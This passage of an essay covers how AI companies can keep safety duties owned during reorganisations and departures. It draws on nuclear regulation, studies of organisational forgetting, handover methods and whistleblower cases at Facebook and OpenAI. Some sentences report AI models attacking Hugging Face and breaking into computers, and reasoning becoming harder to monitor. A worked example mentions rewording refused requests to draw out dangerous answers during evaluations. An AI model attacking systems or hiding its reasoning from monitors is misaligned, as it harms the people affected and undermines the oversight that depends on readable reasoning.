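ONR also warns inspectors about "salami slicing", in which a company breaks a major change into small ones and assesses each separately, for example by moving three people in March, four in May and five in July. Inspectors therefore look through the register for linked changes, and operators are supposed to review the cumulative effect of all their changes. The Ministry of Defence needed these checks on cumulative change more than any other part of the procedure.

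The assessment begins with a list of everyone affected and everything they do, including duties outside their main jobs, such as a role in an emergency. In the next step, which HSE calls mapping, the company traces each task from its present owner to its future one and checks for any it has missed. HSE recommends keeping a permanent register of people and their safety duties, so that the company doesn't have to compile the list from scratch for each reorganisation.

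The company then has to check whether the new owners have the skill to do the work and how many hours all their tasks will take together. ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors, says that filling a post is not enough if the person in it can't realistically do the job. HSE also recommends testing the new arrangement against possible emergencies, because it may work in an ordinary week but fail in a crisis.

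Both regulators want the staff concerned to take part, since they know things about their work that nobody has written down. This is difficult for a company that wants to keep planned redundancies confidential. An up-to-date register lets managers do much of the mapping in private, but they should leave time between the announcement and the change for staff to point out what is missing from the register.

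For important changes, ONR suggests shadow working, in which people try out the new arrangement before anybody relies on it. The plan can include hold points, where the change pauses until someone confirms that the necessary preparations are complete. If the possible harm is serious, the company may need to remain able to undo the change for a time. A reorganisation is much harder to undo than a software update, because people who have left may not want to come back.

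After the change, the company checks whether the new arrangement works. HSE advises planning this review for six months to a year later, because damage can be slow to appear. It also advises measuring things such as overtime and maintenance backlogs before the change, for later comparison.

### A team of twelve, split three ways

Suppose the invented chatbot company has a 12-person evaluation team that tests new models for dangerous abilities. Managers plan to move five members to research, four to product and three to security. They also plan to abolish the post of head of evaluations, whose holder will be one of the five moving to research. Everybody has a manager and a job title on the new organisation chart, so nothing seems to be missing.

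A reviewer spends two days with the team's records and finds 44 items that need an owner: nine open warnings, 15 regular tests and 20 general duties, such as controlling who can open the restricted test store. Only one person knows how to run six of the tests. The reviewer then asks each new department, in writing, which items it accepts.

| Item | Total | Research | Product | Security | No owner |
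|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General duties | 20 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Open warnings | 9 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Tests that several people can run | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Tests that only one person can run | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| All items | 44 | 16 | 12 | 5 | 11 |

A quarter of the items have no owner, although all 12 people are staying at the company in new jobs. The head of evaluations held all four general duties, including telling senior managers when a test result should delay a launch. The four warnings also name that post as the one that must respond, and one concerns a model due for release in nine days.

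Each of the three tests has a different problem. The engineer responsible for the first has decided to resign instead of moving. The woman who runs the second is moving to product, whose staff have no access to the restricted test store. The third takes ten hours a week, and its only operator is moving to security, where her new manager has already planned 38 hours of other work. That makes a 48-hour week, so she will either drop the test or rush it.

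Most of this takes little effort to fix before the change. The company gives the four duties and four warnings to the head of safety, who agrees to answer the urgent warning before the launch. It grants the second operator access to the store and takes eight hours of other work away from the third. The departing engineer has to teach her successor, and the company checks that he has learned by asking him to run her test, without help, on an older model known to have the dangerous ability.

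For four weeks, the old and new owners then both do the work that is changing hands, and the old owners' results count. Before starting, the managers write down what would stop the transfer:

- an open warning has nobody to answer it for more than two working days;
- a department misses a test that it has to run before a launch;
- the old and new operators of a test get different results and can't explain why.

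In the second week, the departing engineer gets a dangerous answer from a new model on 11 of 25 attempts, and her successor does so on only three. He gets fewer because he doesn't reword a request when the model refuses, as she does. She had never thought of rewording as part of the test, and he had passed earlier because the older model seldom refused. The company delays that one transfer until he gets similar results and goes ahead with the rest of the reorganisation.

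Six months later, someone goes through the 44 items again and asks each owner to show the latest result or decision. Some items may still have lapsed, most likely among the 16 in research if a big project has come along, but the company would know which ones.

Under ONR's scheme, this change would be at least category 2 because it transfers important safety responsibilities. It might be category 1, whose examples include changes involving more than one division. ONR expects the operator to choose the higher category in borderline cases.

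### What the AI rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, doesn't require companies to review a reorganisation before it takes effect. Neither does SB 53, the California law on advanced AI models signed that September. They also don't require a company to tell anyone before it changes the team responsible for severe risks. The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 don't promise a review or advance notice either.

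The EU code, which companies sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest. Signatories must allocate responsibility for managing severe risks, give the people responsible adequate resources and describe the arrangement in their safety frameworks. They must also keep the frameworks up to date and send each new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. So if a company changed an arrangement that its framework described, the AI Office should eventually hear about it. But the notice would come after the decision, and a framework that described responsibilities only in general terms might not need changing.

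SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their internal governance, and to publish any material change to it, with reasons, within 30 days. This notice also comes after the change, and it covers only changes to the document, so a company could replace everyone who carries out the framework without changing its text. The public learned from a newspaper that OpenAI had divided up its Preparedness work in July 2026.

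California already requires more of its oil refineries. The state's refinery safety rule, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, defines "change" to include any organisational alteration that could affect a process. Under the proposed version, as summarised by the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA (2016), a team must analyse any reorganisation or staffing change, and the refinery's manager must then certify that the change will not make a major accident more likely.

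Federal law is weaker because the national standard for chemical plants requires a review when a company changes its equipment or procedures, but not when it reorganises. After Texas City, the CSB asked the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, to extend this requirement to reorganisations, staffing changes and budget cuts. Six years later, the board still classed OSHA's response as unacceptable (CSB, 2013).

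Even without a law requiring it, an AI company could promise in its safety framework to give its board or an outside assessor 20 working days' notice before it moves or abolishes a team named there. It might also promise the same notice before changing the head of safety's place in the hierarchy, since ONR lists removing that person from the executive or board among the changes that can weaken safety.

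### Whether AI companies move too fast for this

One objection is that an AI company may reorganise several times a year, and a procedure designed for reactors would paralyse it. This is partly right, because staff who don't know where they will be working next month get distracted or look for other jobs, and HSE itself says that most responsible companies try to keep such periods short. A company that ran a four-week trial could lose some of the people it was trying to keep.

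But reviewing the 44 items in the example takes only about 15 hours, at 20 minutes each. The trial applies only to work that is changing hands, and the people who run most of the tests will continue to do so after they move.

Under the British scheme, replacing one person with another in the same post doesn't normally trigger a review. ONR also accepts that new organisations develop quickly and won't always get things right first time, and it wants their procedures to "enable rather than constrain" that development.

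A company also has to be able to move staff immediately, for example when its models have broken into someone else's computers. It can treat the move as a temporary change with an end date, and review it if it lasts longer. Contra Costa County in California, which has several refineries, counts a staffing change as permanent after 90 days, according to Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Changes* (2024). An AI company might set a limit of 30 days.

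Frequent reorganisation also makes the review more necessary, because unnoticed losses accumulate from one change to the next. If each change leaves a quarter of the remaining owned items without an owner and nobody notices, 33 of the original 44 still have one after the first change, about 25 after the second and about 19 after the third. Real losses would be less regular, since people pick up neglected work when they see it.

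### Whether such reviews work

The evidence that these reviews prevent accidents is weak. It consists mainly of investigators' judgements, made in hindsight, about what a review would have found. The Longford Royal Commission had difficulty linking the explosion to the other reorganisation it examined, which gave operators more responsibility and cut the number of supervisors. It said only that an assessment of that change "may have exposed" weaknesses in training and operators' knowledge.

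Investigators also study the reorganisations that came before disasters. Many other companies must have moved their engineers or cut their safety staff without assessing the risk and had no accident. A proper test would compare accident rates at companies that review their reorganisations with rates at similar companies that don't. A 2002 survey cited by the CSB found that only 44% of chemical companies covered organisational change in their review programmes, so the data for such a comparison may once have existed. But the CSB gives no accident rates for the two groups, and neither HSE nor ONR cites such a comparison in its guidance. In 2003 HSE admitted that the effects of organisational change were less well understood than those of changes to equipment, and that robust, generally accepted methods were lacking.

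A review can also become a formality. The Nimrod had a safety case and Texas City had a review procedure, but neither prevented a fatal accident. A manager who has already announced a reorganisation will want it approved, and may choose a reviewer who will approve it. The reviewer should therefore come from outside the departments concerned and be able to hold back a transfer.

The case for trying one at an AI company rests on the more modest claim that a review can find duties without owners before anyone depends on them. A company could easily check this by recording how many gaps each review finds and how many more turn up in the following six months. If careful reviews keep finding none, and none turn up later, the company can stop reviewing reorganisations of that size.

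## Handing over the work of people who leave

Even when a review of a reorganisation finds an owner for every safety duty, the new owner may not know how to do the work, and a handover should teach them. How much effort the handover deserves depends on how much knowledge an organisation loses when people leave. Economists have tried to measure this loss by counting the hours that factories need to build ships and aircraft.

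### How fast factories forget

During the Second World War, American shipyards built 2,708 Liberty cargo ships, nearly all to one design. Labour per ship fell by more than half in three years as the yards gained practice. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple used data from 13 yards to study how long this learning lasted. *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry* (Bongers, 2017) reports their estimate that only 3.2% of what a yard knew at the start of a year would remain at the end of it.

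Such rapid forgetting may not have happened. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used the original records in the US National Archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships. The new estimates of forgetting were much smaller and "may well be zero".

Argote and her colleagues also introduced a formula that later studies have used. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, writes it as

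Eₜ = δEₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

where E is the firm's stock of experience in a given month, q is the number of units it built in a month, and δ is the share of old experience that survives from one month to the next. Take a yard with experience worth 100 ships that builds four more in a month. If δ is 0.96, it keeps 96, adds four and is back at 100. If δ is 0.75, it keeps 75 and ends the month with 79, and it would have to build 25 ships a month to stay level. If the yard builds nothing for a year, its experience falls to 100 × δ¹², which is 61 in the first case and about 3 in the second.

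Benkard applied the formula to the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took about a sixth as much labour as the first. Then the labour per plane began to rise, which an ordinary learning curve can't explain because it assumes that more practice always helps. A model with δ at about 0.96 closely fitted both the fall and the rise. It implied that doubling the firm's experience would cut the labour for a plane by 35–40%. By that estimate, a firm that lost 39% of its experience in an idle year would need roughly 40% more labour for its next plane.

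| Estimate | Share of experience kept each month | Share left after a year without building |
|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 75% | 3% |
| Benkard, TriStar | 96% | 61% |
| Thompson, Liberty ships, lowest estimate | 100% | 100% |

Lockheed lost experience even when workers stayed with the company. Its union contract required it to fill vacancies from within where it could, and let senior workers facing layoff take the jobs of junior ones. As many as ten people could change jobs because of one opening, and each then needed training. Benkard thinks this helps explain the high rate of forgetting. An AI company that reshuffles its staff twice a year may have the same problem.

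Benkard's data could not separate the effect of turnover from that of individual workers getting rusty. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two using records of ambulance companies and their crews, and found that turnover did twice as much damage as fading skill. The distinction is useful because practice can restore a worker's faded skills but not the skills lost when someone leaves.

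Other economists doubt that factories lose much know-how. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a study of strikes during production of the TriStar and another airliner, the MD-80. Costs rose slightly just before and after each strike, then soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had filled in for the strikers on the assembly line, and the economists argued that a firm loses less know-how when its managers can do the work. But strikers come back, so strikes are weaker evidence of what happens when people leave for good.

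These estimates range from almost no loss to almost total loss, and they all concern how efficiently a factory does something it does every week. A safety team also has to remember things it needs only once a year, such as why a threshold is 0.3. A shipyard usually finds out that it has forgotten something when the next ship takes longer to build, but the owner of a weakened filter may not find out, because the only change they see may be a drop in complaints.

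### Procedures, and code that nobody knows

Set procedures seem to help with routine work when staff leave. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) tracked the American stores of a large retail chain for 48 months. Stores that lost more staff had lower profit margins and worse customer service on average, but the effect was weaker where managers closely followed the company's procedures for running a store. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) compared 30 divisions of one agency and found that, for tasks with firm rules, some turnover was associated with better performance, but high turnover was associated with worse performance.

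Both studies observed workplaces without assigning turnover at random, so bad management may have caused both the turnover and the financial losses. They also cover jobs that consist mostly of following procedures. The chatbot company's product team followed its procedure exactly and still missed the split requests. A procedure can keep a test running after its designer leaves, but the next person can't use it to recognize when the test no longer works.

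A software project's history shows who last changed each line, so it is possible to count the code that departing staff leave behind. Rigby, Zhou and colleagues did this for Google's Chrome browser and a project at Avaya, a telecommunications company, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*. They treated a file as abandoned when people who had since left were the last to edit at least 90% of its lines. Nassif and Robillard give the figures for Chrome in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*.

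| Files newly abandoned in a quarter | Avaya | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 130 | 132 |
| Mean | 209 | 194 |
| Average for the worst 5% of quarters | 797 | 709 |

The losses come in bursts. In a typical quarter, about 130 files in each project lost their knowledgeable owner, but in a bad quarter the number could be five or six times higher. The bottom row is the least certain, because the study covered only eight quarters at Avaya and 17 at Chrome and estimated the extremes from a fitted curve. Nassif and Robillard repeated the study on eight open-source projects, including Chrome's, and again found bursts. In five of the eight, more than half of the abandoned files still existed two years later and had no new owner.

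A colleague who reviewed the code in an abandoned file may understand it well without having edited it. The measure still takes little enough effort that a safety team can run it on its own filters and tests every month to get a list of files to check.

Rigby and colleagues also tried to name a successor for each file automatically, using records of who had worked on what. Their method picked the right person 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% at Chrome, and they estimated that such successors could reduce the risk of loss by as much as 15%. The method is useful for a first suggestion, but a manager would do better to ask the person who is leaving.

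In both studies, real departures usually did less damage than simulated departures of randomly chosen people, probably because heavy contributors were less likely to leave. This pattern may not hold for AI safety teams, since several of the people who left at Google and OpenAI had been leading the team.

### What the makers of Fogbank did not know

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76. A plant in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency responsible had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The trouble with Fogbank added $69 million to the cost of the refurbishment and delayed it by at least a year.

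Poor records were only part of the problem, according to an account that Los Alamos National Laboratory published the same year in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. Engineers built a new plant and worked out the old process, but the material still came out wrong. They eventually found that modern cleaning methods removed an impurity from one of the ingredients. The old methods had left it in, and the original workers had never known that Fogbank depended on it.

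Better notes from the 1980s, or even the most careful handover, would therefore still have left out the step that mattered. The engineers recovered because they could compare new material with old, saw that something was wrong, and kept looking.

The result of an AI safety test can depend on a flaw that the tester doesn't know about. Suppose her old script has a bug that resends a request whenever the connection drops. About one request in ten gets a second try, and some of the dangerous answers come from those retries. Her successor rewrites the script, fixes the bug and gets a lower score, which everybody takes as a sign that the model is safer. She couldn't have warned him in her notes because she didn't know about the bug.

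The company can guard against this by keeping the old script, its settings, the raw transcripts and a copy of the model she tested. Her successor first runs the old script on the old model, then runs his new script on the same model. If the scores differ, he can investigate why before he tests anything new. He can also change one step at a time to see which steps affect the result, which may teach him things she never knew.

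### The Tennessee Valley Authority's method

No company has time to do this for every job. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, faced a wave of retirements around 2000 and developed a simple way to choose which jobs to start with. The International Atomic Energy Agency included it in a 2006 guide for nuclear operators.

Managers score each job from 1 to 5 on how soon its holder is likely to leave, and again on how hard that person would be to replace. At TVA, a 5 on the first scale meant retirement in the current or next financial year, and a 1 meant the sixth year or later. A 5 on the second meant critical unwritten knowledge, years of training and no ready successor, and a 1 meant common skills that a new recruit would already have. Managers then multiply the two scores, for a maximum of 25. At TVA, a job that scored 20 or more needed immediate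 action, one between 16 and 19 needed a staffing plan, and one between 10 and 15 needed some thought about how to fill it.

For the jobs near the top, managers ask what knowledge the company would lose, what would happen without it and what to do about it. They can document the work, train a successor, share it with others or drop it.

An AI company would have to shorten the scales, because few of its staff will stay for six years. Suppose the chatbot company gives a 5 to someone who will probably leave within three months, a 3 to someone who will probably leave within a year, and a 1 to someone who will probably stay for more than two years. It then scores three jobs.

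| Job | How soon | How hard to replace | Product | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who maintains the biology filter | 5: leaves in four weeks | 4: one colleague knows part of the job | 20 | Train a successor, starting today |
| Tester who runs the hacking tests | 3: contract ends in ten months | 5: nobody else can run them | 15 | Share the work with a second tester |
| Analyst who compiles a weekly report on refused requests | 5: leaves next month | 1: anyone on the team could do it | 5 | Drop the report, after asking its readers |

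Somebody should check what the analyst's report is for before cutting it. A report that nobody has opened since spring may be useless, but it may also be the only place where a sudden attack on the filter would show up.

The tester's score understates the risk. Her job scores 15, just short of needing a staffing plan, but it would score 25 if she resigned tomorrow. TVA could ask its staff when they expected to retire. An AI company mostly can't predict who will take another offer, and a file of managers' guesses would do harm if anyone found it. For safety work, it would be more sensible to give everyone a 5 for how soon they might leave. Jobs would then rank by the second score alone, which puts the tester first.

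Delta Air Lines had lost many experienced mechanics in the 1990s and suffered delays and higher costs as a result. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategies for Preventing a Knowledge-Loss Crisis*, when 11,000 employees were leaving after the attacks of September 2001, managers looked for people in jobs with few backups, people with many contacts inside and outside the company, and people whom colleagues turned to in a crisis. Job descriptions may not identify the last group, but a safety team could find them by asking each member whom they would call if a filter failed overnight.

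### Four weeks with the filter engineer

The filter engineer leaves in four weeks. If her manager asks her to write down everything she knows, she'll probably produce twenty pages on how the filter works, most of which her successor could learn from the code. She won't mention the things she no longer notices she does.

Asking about particular incidents works better, because people remember what they did in a crisis more easily than they can state their own rules. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed this kind of interview in the 1980s, working with fire commanders who made decisions in seconds and often could not explain how. The interviewer asks for one difficult case and lets the person describe it without interruption. The two of them then build a timeline and mark each point where things could have gone differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the person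 noticed, what she expected to happen, what else she considered and what a beginner would have got wrong.

The engineer picks a night in August when the filter's refusals doubled within an hour. The colleague on call thought the filter was broken and wanted to raise the threshold. The engineer first checked the language of the refused requests, saw that most were in Portuguese, and found that schools in Brazil had an exam the next day. The interviewer asks why she checked the language, and she says the filter has always scored Portuguese too high because its training data had so little of it, which isn't in any document. The interviewer then asks what would have made her suspect an attack instead, and she says one account writing in several languages.

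Three or four incidents are enough if her successor conducts the interviews himself, and they should include one that she got wrong. People tidy up their memories and may invent a reason for a lucky guess, so the successor should check what he can. In ten minutes, he can run some harmless Portuguese questions through the filter and see how they score.

In the second week he does the work and she watches. She should keep quiet unless he is about to cause harm, and make a note each time she wants to interrupt. Those notes are more useful than her twenty pages, because they list what he doesn't know. He needs hard cases as well as ordinary ones. When the 12-person team split, one successor passed his trial only because it was too easy.

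By the third week, he should be retraining the filter and answering complaints without her in the room. Meanwhile, she puts her list of unfinished business in order, starting with open warnings. For each one, she confirms that the keeper named in the record is staying and is still willing to pursue it. The list should also include overruled warnings that something could reopen. For Warning 7, somebody has to check on 1 February 2027 that the company is scoring whole conversations.

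Her successor signs for each item and can refuse any he doesn't understand. She also adds concerns she never recorded, however vague, because this is her last chance to do so as an employee. A note such as "I never trusted the scores for chemistry" would give him somewhere to start.

The fourth week is spare. Something will have gone wrong by then.

### What people say in exit interviews

Most large companies already interview people who leave, but they usually ask about pay, managers and reasons for going. The interviewer is from the personnel department and could not follow a technical answer, such as one about Portuguese biology questions. An exit interview is therefore a poor substitute for a handover, though it might bring out a safety concern that the person leaving had been afraid to raise.

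The evidence on whether people speak candidly when they leave is discouraging. In 1985 Zarandona and Camuso compared the reasons departing employees gave a company for leaving with the reasons they gave 18 months later. The share citing pay and benefits fell from 38% to 12%, while the share blaming their supervisor rose from 4% to 24%. Some may have changed their minds or grown bitter with time, but the simpler explanation is that people who still need a reference choose a reason that won't offend anyone.

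Companies also make little use of the answers they get in exit interviews. Everett Spain and Boris Groysberg reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 that about three quarters of the companies they surveyed held these interviews. Fewer than a third of the executives at those companies could name anything their company had done as a result.

An AI company could improve on the usual exit interview with little effort. Someone who understands the work but is outside the leaver's reporting line would ask her which safeguard she trusts least, which warning she thinks the company answered badly, and what she expects to go wrong in the next year. The same person would ask again six months or a year later. By then she may speak more freely, though she will know less about the current systems and may work for a competitor. Any concern she raises should become a warning record with a named owner,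 because otherwise it will go unread, along with her answers about pay.

### Short stays and sudden exits

TVA could plan for people who had spent thirty years in a job and gave a year's notice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described a much newer staff in an interview with Wired. He recalled that at a meeting of about 60 of the company's safety staff, around the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, only five or six had been there before GPT-3, which OpenAI had released less than three years earlier. Adler had also left by January 2025, when *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported his departure.

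This is one person's memory of one meeting, and it doesn't measure how many people had left. A team that grows from six people to 60 without losing anyone will also be nine-tenths newcomers. OpenAI was growing fast in those years, although it had lost a group of senior researchers who went on to found Anthropic. Either way, each veteran had about ten colleagues who might need to ask why something was done a certain way. A careful handover takes much of a month, and a veteran can't give one to each of them.

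Many people also leave without a final month in which to hand over their work. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* (2021), Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three software companies and collected 41 cases of knowledge lost when someone left a project. He sorted the cases by whether the departure was sudden or expected, permanent or temporary, and complete or partial. A sudden, complete departure is likely to do the most damage. A competitor's job offer can easily cause one, because the employer may cut off the leaver's access the same day. Dismissals, such as those of three OpenAI employees over leaks in October 2026, can also leave no time for a handover.

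A transfer within the company can be nearly as bad as a departure. One developer told Robillard that a team had moved to another project after its handover and was so busy that "we cannot even ask them questions". A manager who approves a transfer should therefore set aside some of the person's time for the old job, perhaps two hours a week for the first three months.

A company can hand over work while nobody is leaving, instead of relying on someone's last week. For every test or safeguard that only one person can manage, it names a second person, who then does the job regularly. This takes less extra time than it seems to. If the hacking tests take ten hours a week and a second tester runs them every fourth week, the total is still ten hours a week once she has learned how, and the first tester has those ten hours free for other work. The extra time goes mainly into learning the job, which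 someone would have to do anyway when the first tester left, probably in a hurry.

The first tester can test the arrangement by taking two weeks' holiday while the second runs everything without calling her. The second tester writes down each point where she gets stuck. Many banks require staff in sensitive jobs to take two consecutive weeks off each year so that someone else has to do their work and can discover any fraud. The same kind of absence would reveal what only the first tester knows. If a launch falls in those two weeks, she can stay within reach, but the second tester adds every call to her to the list.

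A second tester reduces the risk a good deal. If each tester has a 30% chance of leaving within a year, and their decisions are unrelated, the chance that both leave is 9%. The actual chance is higher because colleagues often leave for the same reason, such as a quarrel over priorities or an invitation to join a leader's new company. At Chrome and Avaya, the losses came in bursts. For the few tests on which a launch depends, the second tester should belong to a different team and report to a different manager.

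## What people who leave may say and take with them

A handover passes a departing employee's knowledge to her successor, but the company still decides what to do with it. If managers have already overruled her warning, or dismiss her before she can hand anything over, the warning may survive only if she can repeat it to someone else. Whether she can depends on her contract, how she leaves and the law.

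### Sophie Zhang's farewell memo

Sophie Zhang was a data scientist at Facebook who looked for fake accounts. Over nearly three years, she found that politicians and parties in several countries were using them to deceive their own citizens. Facebook dismissed her in September 2020, citing poor performance. BuzzFeed News reported that she turned down about $64,000 in severance pay because it required her to promise not to disparage the company. On her last day, she posted a memo of about 6,600 words on Facebook's internal network.

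She wrote that Facebook had taken nine months to act on a network of fake accounts and pages promoting the president of Honduras, and about a year to start looking into another that harassed the opposition in Azerbaijan. She also wrote that she had decided largely by herself which countries to pursue, although she was a junior employee. Whoever took over the work would have wanted to know all of this, particularly which cases were still open.

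Zhang later told MIT Technology Review that Facebook deleted the memo and restored an edited version only after employees protested. Facebook also asked her to remove a password-protected copy from her own website. She offered to do so if the company restored the original, and the next day her web host took down her whole site after Facebook complained. It is reasonable for a company to edit a memo like hers because manipulators could learn from it how they are caught, but that risk is a poor reason to delete it.

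The memo survived because somebody leaked it to BuzzFeed News, which published extracts within days. Facebook disputed her account of its priorities and said it had taken down many such networks. Her managers had heard most of her warnings long before and ranked them below other work.

### The research that Frances Haugen copied

In December 2020, Facebook dispersed its civic integrity team, which worked on political misinformation and election interference, and said a larger group would continue the work. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, took this as a sign that Facebook was giving up the work. She resigned the next spring and stayed for a month to hand over her projects. She also copied tens of thousands of pages from the internal network, where many employees could read them. She gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies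 tell investors, and to The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories about them in September 2021.

The papers let outsiders compare Facebook's public statements with what its staff had written privately. A system called cross-check gave prominent users extra review before Facebook removed their posts, and exempted some of them from the usual penalties. In a 2019 internal review, staff had concluded, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." Facebook had told its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its decisions, that the system affected only a small number of decisions, but the papers showed that it covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020.

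Some of the other findings lacked necessary context. One slide reported that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook replied that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. The reply shows how easily a copied slide can mislead readers who can't question the people who made it, though it doesn't refute the finding about body image.

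Facebook still had all of this on its network, where Haugen found it. The public, and the board that was supposed to check Facebook's decisions, would probably not have seen it without her. The leak also led Facebook to limit how many employees could read some of this research.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Zhang turned down money Facebook offered her to leave quietly. People who left OpenAI could lose money they had already earned. Much of their pay came as equity, a share in the company's future value, which is "vested" once the employee has worked long enough to own it.

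On 17 May 2024, two days after Jan Leike resigned, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo had left in April without signing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his stake at nearly $2 million.

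The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the clause. On 22 May Vox published company documents that contained it, some with Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as executives often do, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, took the blame for not catching the problem earlier. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where it had made the same promise in return.

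Some doubt remained about whether former employees could sell their equity. Because OpenAI was private, employees could sell mainly through sales that the company arranged. That summer, US senators asked OpenAI to give up any power to keep its critics out of those sales. The company answered that it had never cancelled vested equity, which was true but did not address whether it could exclude critics from the sales.

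Nobody knows how many people kept quiet because of the agreement. OpenAI apparently never carried out its threat to take away equity, but the threat alone could have been enough to silence people. Dropping the clause had at least one visible benefit for the record. When OpenAI published a new explanation of its GPT-2 decision in 2025, Miles Brundage, who had resigned five months after the change, disputed it in a public post. Under the old agreement, that post could have cost him his equity.

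On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo was among them. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

- not to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay;
- to set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
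- to let current and former staff raise such concerns openly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about a risk after other routes have failed.

Companies have most reason to resist the fourth, because the person with the grievance would decide whether the other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first. A warning record with a deadline for a reply would settle much of the remaining disagreement. If nobody has answered by then, the internal route has failed by the company's own rule. An author who has received an answer and simply disagrees with it has a much weaker case for publishing secrets.

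### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how the company's models came to attack Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

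OpenAI has explained the firings only in general terms. In a 9 October statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

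OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats, with messages set to disappear, between them and Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs. OpenAI had reason to worry about security because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met.

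The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees published on 8 October. They deny leaking to the press and say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and says internal policies were still being developed while he worked on it.

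Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people can spot a model planning something harmful. The letter says he did this with the knowledge of board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had access to the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

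Both sides could be partly right. An employee whose job is to share some sensitive information can easily share too much, especially if the company is still writing the rules. OpenAI has not published the rules or its evidence. The researchers would also have a stronger case if they could produce the complete chats. People who work on security have good reasons to use disappearing messages, but doing so destroys the best evidence of what they did not say.

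The company could have avoided much of this dispute by writing a one-page list, before the investigation began, of what Korbak could tell METR, what he had to clear first, and with whom. An outside evaluator's contract may contain such terms, but the employee who talks to the evaluator needs them too. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for clear rules of this kind.

The dismissals also left no time for a handover. In posts quoted by Forlini, Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Among other things, he had been investigating why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. METR had published its report in late August, and Korbak's colleagues and files may cover most of the rest, but nobody could ask him which results he distrusted. A company that must remove someone's access immediately can still pay them for a few supervised interviews, with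 a lawyer present if necessary.

Korbak and colleagues, who are hardly neutral, write that people still at OpenAI are now afraid to speak. No published survey tests this claim, but it is plausible because employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke may avoid many harmless conversations. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of four outside groups that would assess its models from inside.

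On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman asking what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire people who share safety information. According to Constantin, they also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives had replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left this out when it answered an earlier letter in August.

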